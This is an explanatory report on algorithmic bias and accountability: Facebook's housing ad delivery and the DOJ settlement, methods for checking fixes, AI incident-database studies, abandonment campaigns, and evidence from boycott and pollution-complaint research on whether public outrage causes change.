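Publicity produced quick changes that were easy to reverse or badly enforced, while legal action produced slower, more binding ones. But even the first change was not a response to publicity alone, because users had filed a lawsuit in November 2016. The later legal cases also relied on journalists' findings, and without ProPublica's reports they might have started much later or not at all.

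By 2019, researchers had found that fixing the targeting was not enough to remove the bias. A group led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University bought advertisements on Facebook and chose the same broad audience for each, but the company's algorithm showed them to very different groups of people. Advertisements for timber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. The researchers also found racial differences in who saw housing advertisements. Limits on targeting could not have prevented these differences, because the algorithm produced them though the advertiser had not asked for them.

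The US Department of Justice sued Meta, as Facebook's owner was by then called, in June 2022 and settled with it on the same day. Meta agreed to drop a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would correct the delivery of housing advertisements. The system compares the people who are eligible to see an advertisement with those who have actually seen it, and adjusts the delivery when the two differ:

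difference = group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the views

The settlement required Meta, by the end of 2023, to keep the difference between each sex's share of the eligible audience and its share of the views to 10 percentage points or less in 91.7% of housing advertisements. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the views, the difference is 8 points. For race, which Meta has to estimate because it does not ask its users, the target was 81.0%. An outside firm checked whether Meta complied.

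In a study published in 2025, researchers led by Basileal Imana of Princeton University tested the system from outside with real advertisements. They found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people.

The researchers argue that the settlement's terms allow this. Suppose an advertisement used to reach 600 men and 400 women from an audience half male and half female. Showing it to 400 of each would remove the difference without helping any women. The terms also count views rather than people, so Meta could improve its figures by showing the same advertisement to the same women again.

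The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. After that date, its terms no longer require Meta to run the system or let anyone check the results, although housing discrimination is still illegal. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system.

The people who missed out on housing got almost nothing. In 2019 Facebook paid just under $5 million to settle with the groups and individuals who had sued. The federal penalty of $115,054 in 2022, the legal maximum, went to the government. Nobody can identify a flat they would have rented if Facebook had shown them the advertisement, whereas pupils whose A-levels the British government regraded could see exactly what they had lost. The past decisions therefore stand, and most of the people affected do not know about them.

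### How to check a fix

The simplest check is to repeat the test that exposed the fault, under the same conditions. ProPublica bought housing advertisements again and found that Facebook's first fix had failed. The researchers who published error rates by product name also retested with the same portraits. The settings have to match too, since IBM and the researchers got very different error rates for the same product by counting different answers.

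Repeating the original test can't show whether a company removed the bias or only fixed the cases in that test, so someone also has to try new data. For Google Photos, this would mean checking whether the software confuses dark-skinned people with other animals or objects, as well as whether it uses the word "gorilla". For Gemini, it would mean adding requests that the first version handled correctly, because errors on those would reveal an overcorrection. For Facebook, it meant checking who was shown the ads after the company limited how advertisers could target them.

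Both tests need enough examples. If a system makes no errors on n independent examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors on n examples, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system that makes no errors on 44 photographs could therefore still have an error rate of almost 7%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 photographs without an error for each group, since a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group.

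Someone should then repeat the tests months later, and again after any major update or change of supplier. Google has changed how its photo search works since the 2023 test, PredPol's business has a new owner, and Meta's agreement had an end date. An operator can make later checks much easier by publishing its test, its results for each group and the version of the software it tested. It can also give users a way to report errors, as Damien asked Apple to do.

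None of these tests shows whether the people harmed before the fix got redress. To find that out, an auditor needs records of whom the system assessed and what it decided. England's exam boards had such records for the A-levels. An operator that deletes the records of old decisions when it replaces a system may make redress impossible, even if the new system is fair.

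## How often change follows outrage, and which conditions matter

Journalists, lawyers and researchers recorded most of the cases in earlier sections because something notable happened in them. Measuring how often outrage changes a biased algorithm would require a list that also includes the biased algorithms nobody complained about, with a record of what became of each. No such list seems to exist, so researchers have counted reported incidents and compared well-documented campaigns. The best evidence on whether outrage causes change comes from research on boycotts and polluting factories.

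### 1,060 reported incidents

Xiao and colleagues used every complete entry received before December 2024 by the AIAAIC repository, an incident database run by volunteers. The entries cover AI harms of every kind, including deepfakes and car crashes, so only some concern bias. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to record which of ten kinds of action had followed each incident, based on a summary of the incident and the linked articles.

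| Action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |
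| New law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |

These are separate totals, and one incident can count towards several of them. The table does not show how many of the 112 design changes came after one of the 95 outcries. The paper also does not compare the rate of change in incidents with and without outcry, which is the comparison needed here. If outcry made no difference, the 95 incidents would have about the same shares as all incidents, so about 10 would include a design change, 4 a discontinuation and 7 a new law or policy. Only counts well above these would suggest that outcry and change go together.

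The figure for outcry is also uncertain. The model was instructed to record outcry only where a source explicitly described public reactions, so an article that reported a fault without mentioning the angry posts about it counted as no outcry. In a test on 200 incidents, the model agreed with human coders 87% of the time about which actions had occurred. For outcry, it agreed in 17 of 20. Because outcry was so rarely recorded, even a small error rate could change the count considerably. If the model missed outcry in just 5% of the other 965 incidents, the true number would be about 143 instead of 95. Such errors would also make any comparison between incidents with and without outcry less reliable, because some incidents with outcry would be counted in the wrong group.

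The counts are more useful for showing who does what. Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes, while regulators and other public bodies imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. People harmed while using a system joined an outcry in 28 incidents but went to court in 84. Press coverage probably explains part of that gap, since reporters can quote a lawsuit but may never see an angry forum post.

The share of incidents with a real consequence depends on the definition. The researchers read the incidents themselves and found "substantial" action, meaning a tangible result beyond words, in 671 of them (63%). That includes investigations with consequences, refunds and redesigns. The model identified a redesign, removal, discontinuation or new rule in only 28%.

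### Who gets an answer

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied another collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports in March 2025. Since 2023, its editors have tried to tag reports that contain an official response from the system's developer or operator. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a tagged response.

This figure does not measure how often systems changed, since a response need only acknowledge the incident. It is also a poor measure of responses. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five met the database's own definition. In the others, a company had answered a question from a journalist or regulator, or the people responding were victims, politicians and others who were not responsible for the system. Xiao and colleagues found statements in half of all incidents largely because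 they counted any public statement, including a denial.

Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay was one of the five genuine responses. According to Richards and colleagues, the official responses promised improvement but never explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

Richards and colleagues also compared how often incidents drew a response when the organisation responsible was known and when it was not. Incidents in which one known organisation had both developed and run the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the operator was known made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. The response rate was therefore roughly 4% for the first group and 15% for the second. The researchers conclude that having somebody to hold responsible does not make a response more likely.

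However, an unknown operator can't have written an official response. Four fifths of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the tagged reports describe how victims, schools and legislators reacted. The difference therefore shows that people demand new laws when they have nobody to blame, but it provides little evidence about whether known operators ignore complaints.

Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted people on Twitter, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it comes largely from these two cases.

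The evidence on the law is a little broader. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users with a system it built and ran itself. The authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trade or data laws. In most of the other four, the company took only minor steps, such as acknowledging the problem or temporarily switching off a feature. Governments that used another organisation's software rarely responded. The exception was Detroit, where the police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but still defended the technology.

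The database can't measure outrage either. Each incident has between one and 58 news reports attached, but that number isn't a reliable gauge of public attention. One of the main contributors told the researchers that they stopped adding reports when new ones contained nothing new, or when they ran out of time.

Allmendinger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking their outcome from company filings, which exist regardless of press coverage. They kept 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents they found in three databases, mainly because the others involved no one who files reports with the US securities regulator. In 1,049 of the 1,901, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk to investors, and in 99 of those (9%) it then did so. However, disclosing a risk does not fix it, and the figures don't separate incidents that angered the public from the rest.

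### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues followed a smaller number of cases, 40 campaigns to get an algorithm abandoned. They built a timeline of each campaign from news articles, court documents and social media posts. By the time they wrote, 24 had succeeded.

"The Fall of an Algorithm" divides campaigns to abandon an algorithm into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Discovery is when people learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. During diagnosis, critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what the state's planned home-care algorithm would do. Dissemination spreads the criticism through social media, the press or, less often,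 street protests. In the dialogue phase, critics argue with the operator, sometimes in court, which leads to a decision to keep, repair or abandon the system. Death covers what happens after abandonment, including what becomes of the algorithm's past decisions. Operators left most of these in place. A campaign can skip phases or go through them more than once.

Johnson and colleagues then compared systems that operators abandoned within days with those that lasted for years, and identified seven factors:

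1. Who uses the system. Consumer products fell faster than systems that organisations use on other people, who may not know about them.
2. What the operator wants from it. Some operators adopted an algorithm to spend less on Medicaid or to raise rents, and critics could attack that aim once they knew it.
3. What depends on it. A chatbot is easier to switch off than an algorithm that other procedures rely on.
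4. Public notice. If the operator announces its plans, people can object before the system harms anyone.
5. Access. Independent audits were very effective, but outsiders can't test a system that only an agency's own staff can use.
6. Visibility. Press coverage was often a turning point, and so were posts that went viral.
7. The law. A new ban on a type of algorithm takes less time and money than a lawsuit under an older law. In the Idaho home-care case, the lawyers put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

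Johnson and colleagues write that prominent cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response from the operator, and that disputes settled in private were significantly less likely to end in abandonment. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance would rarely produce, but the main text of their paper reports no statistical test and doesn't count how many prominent and obscure cases ended each way. The claims rest on thematic analysis, in which researchers read the material and group what recurs. This method is good for finding factors that might matter, but it can't measure how much they matter.

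A test on 40 cases would also need a very large difference to give a clear answer. If 15 of 20 prominent campaigns succeeded (75%) and 9 of 20 obscure ones did (45%), chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

The choice of cases also makes the comparison harder. Johnson and colleagues started with cases they knew from research on resistance to harmful algorithms, and their web searches included the phrase "algorithm abandonment", which favours campaigns that succeeded. Among similar cases, they preferred those with the most public documents, so obscure campaigns were unlikely to be included. They also counted a product such as PredPol as abandoned if a single customer dropped it.

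### Why success stories prove so little

None of these studies compares how often biased algorithms get fixed with and without public outrage. Suppose 1,000 algorithms are biased. Outrage breaks out over 100 of them, and the operators fix 30. Nobody gets angry about the other 900, and the operators fix 270 of those. The rate is 30% in both groups, so outrage has had no effect. Yet a campaigner could truthfully list 30 systems that operators fixed after a public outcry, and a researcher could write a detailed history of each.

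News coverage can make this absence of an effect look like a large one. An operator has little reason to announce that it has repaired a fault nobody noticed. Suppose every repair that follows outrage becomes public, but only one in ten of the quiet ones does:

| | Biased systems | Repairs | Repairs the public hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| No outrage | 900 | 270 (30%) | 27 (3%) |

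Someone who relied on published repairs would conclude that outrage makes a repair ten times as likely. A real incident database would also miss most of the 900 quiet faults, so it is hard to say how far off its figures would be, or even whether they would be too high or too low.

Even a complete record could make outrage look more effective than it is, because the faults that make people angry may be the ones that operators would fix anyway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 faults cause outrage, and operators fix 60% of obvious, simple faults and 10% of obscure, difficult ones, whatever the public does. If 80 of the 100 faults that cause outrage are obvious and simple, operators will fix 50 of the 100 (48 + 2). If only 180 of the other 900 are obvious and simple, operators will fix 180 of the 900 (108 + 72). Operators then fix 50% of the faults that cause outrage and 20% of the others, even though outrage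 has no effect. Severity can create the same false impression. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders will anger the public, but it would also alarm a conscientious manager who hadn't seen the public's reaction.

Other biases make outrage look weaker than it is. An operator that fixes a fault after the first private email never faces public anger, so stubborn operators are overrepresented among public cases. One company's scandal may also frighten competitors into checking and repairing their own systems, and those repairs would be wrongly counted as happening without outrage.

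Because of these problems, the success rate a study finds depends heavily on how the researchers chose their cases.

| Study | Cases | How cases got in | Share with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues | 61 | Authorities had paused, cancelled or banned the system | 100%, by design |
| Pi and colleagues | 43 | Well-documented demands on an operator or authority | 70% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 | Well-documented campaigns for abandonment | 60% |
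| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 | Any complete entry in an incident database | 28% |

The studies also define change differently, so selection does not explain all of the variation. But change is less common in the collections with looser entry requirements, and none of the collections includes faults that went unreported. The studies are not independent either. Pi and colleagues looked for candidates among Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases and the 48 that Richards and colleagues studied, so similar conclusions may partly reflect the same disputes.

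### Boycotts and press coverage

Research on boycotts has an advantage over these studies because it compares companies that conceded with companies that didn't, and measures how much attention each boycott got. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) analysed boycotts of US companies reported in major national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger for companies whose reputations had already been falling.

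Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that about a quarter of 133 boycotts, which targeted 177 companies, won a concession. Racial discrimination was the second most common grievance, after religious ones, according to King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011). In 2001, for example, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and said it would spend 35% more with minority businesses.

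King argues that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's image, and less by reducing its sales. Kellogg School reports that the boycotted companies' share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by about 0.7% for each day of national coverage. This is better evidence that investors notice public criticism than the three-event study of technology shares described earlier, because King looked at the companies under attack and at many more events. Companies with high reputations got 4.4 times as much coverage as companies not on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms. A complaint about Apple or Google may therefore have more effect than the same complaint about a little-known supplier.

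Established organisations also got more coverage for their boycotts than informal groups did, and street demonstrations and celebrity support helped. The effect of celebrity support fits the Apple Card dispute, in which well-known complainants played a part.

The number of angry posts is a poor guide to the damage a boycott does. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes how, in 2020, calls to boycott the food company Goya far outnumbered calls to buy its products. More than 1,500 news stories named Goya in the headline, and only 18 of them mentioned the campaign to buy more. Yet Goya's chief executive claimed that sales had risen by 1,000%, so researchers had to use shopping records to find out what customers had done. An operator facing many angry posts has the same difficulty judging how many users will leave.

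King's results apply only partly to biased algorithms. Every boycott in the sample had already reached a national newspaper, so the study compares more coverage with less and leaves out complaints that got none. Journalists may also write more about a boycott that seems to be succeeding. Boycotts are also organised demands on companies that depend on their customers' goodwill, whereas people who need Medicaid can't boycott it, and the British public doesn't buy face-matching software from Cognitec.

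Companies may also have become less likely to give in to public pressure. Because many now face activists from both political sides, King has suggested that some would do better to "wait it out", according to Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research. If so, success rates from 1990 to 2005 may be higher than today's.

### An experiment with public complaints

The best evidence on whether publicity causes change comes from an experiment on Chinese factories. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) randomly chose which polluters would face public complaints. Unlike the audits of face-analysis software, their experiment separates the effect of publicity from that of a private warning.

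China requires 24,620 of its most polluting plants to have sensors that report their emissions every hour, and anyone can look up the results. Researchers assigned about five sevenths of the plants to private complaints, one seventh to public complaints and one seventh to none. From May to December 2020, a volunteer complained whenever a plant in either of the first two groups broke an emission limit. Private complaints went to the regulator or the plant by direct message, website or telephone. Public complaints were posted on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator, but used almost the same wording as the private ones.

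This design solves the main problems in the invented example. The sensors recorded every plant's emissions whether or not anyone complained, so unpublicized improvements counted too. Because the complaints were assigned at random, plants with severe or easily fixed problems should have been spread evenly across the groups.

SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that public complaints about polluting plants cut violations by more than 60% compared with no complaints. Sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 12.2%, and a standard measure of water pollution fell by 3.7%. Private complaints led to only modest improvements. Most of the gains came from plants that had often broken the limits before.

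The researchers also varied how popular the public complaints looked by paying a firm to add likes and shares to half of the posts, which raised the average from 0.66 to 10.56 per post. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant, and their replies were twice as long. The complaints were otherwise alike, so the extra attention must have caused the difference. This part of the experiment measured how hard the regulators worked, not how much pollution followed.

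Buntaine and colleagues tested whether the complaints pulled regulators away from other plants by assigning 95% of plants to complaints in some cities and 70% in others. If regulators had just moved inspectors from one plant to another, the plants not assigned to complaints should have polluted more in the cities with more complaints. They polluted no more, and if anything less.

The effect seems to have come from officials' fear of unrest. Regulators told the researchers that several local directors had lost their jobs because of protests over pollution, and that they watched social media so they could deal with complaints before anger spread. In the journal version, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) conclude that public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest. The experiment tested something closer to the threat of outrage than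 to outrage itself, since ten likes on a post don't amount to outrage and the researchers found no sign that the posts led other citizens to complain.

The complaints were also made under unusually favorable conditions. A sensor had recorded each violation, the limit was already law, and the regulator could inspect the plant and punish it. When the researchers visited plants, they found that almost all the large ones already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save money. Someone who suspects LinkedIn of showing women's posts to fewer people has no sensor, no legal limit on the difference and no existing fix that the company could turn back on. The experiment is good evidence that a public complaint can achieve more than the same complaint made privately, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a biased algorithm.

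### Which conditions have the best support

The list below ranks five conditions by how well the evidence supports them. A condition near the bottom may matter just as much, but researchers have tested it less well.

1. Visibility. The pollution experiment shows that it can cause change, and the boycott studies link it to concessions. The evidence from algorithms themselves is weaker, consisting mostly of Johnson and colleagues' untested comparison and the four disputes that Li and colleagues studied. Visibility isn't always necessary, since Booking.com corrected its hotel scores after very little publicity.

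2. Official power. Regulators imposed most of the penalties that Xiao and colleagues counted, and Facebook's changes to its housing advertisements became more binding once lawyers and public authorities were involved. In the pollution experiment, most complaints went to a regulator that could act on them, so nobody knows how well publicity would have worked without one. Official power also has to reach the operator, as Clearview AI's unpaid European fines show.

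3. A clear defect. The audits of face-analysis software provide the best evidence, though not proof, since Microsoft and Amazon nearly closed the published gaps in gender classification but not the unaudited ones in estimating age. Officials' doubts about whether a system worked at all also contributed to half of the government cancellations that Redden and colleagues studied. But people have won changes without proving a defect, as the Apple Card and Arkansas cases show.

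4. A cheap fix. This fits nearly every fast response, including Twitter's cropping and Google's pause on Gemini's pictures of people. The weakness is hindsight, because researchers judged the cost when they already knew the outcome. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome could estimate the cost from a description of the system at the time of the complaint, which would be a fairer test.

5. An available substitute. The main support is the contrast between England's quick reversal on A-level grades and Idaho's long struggle to replace its home-care formula. The evidence is much the same as for a cheap fix, since having a substitute is one of the things that make abandonment cheap. It matters mainly for systems that do a necessary job. Google could pause Gemini's pictures of people without offering anything in their place.

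The conditions probably also depend on one another, as Pi and colleagues argue, but there are far too few cases to test this. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so 43 cases would give an average of little more than one per combination.
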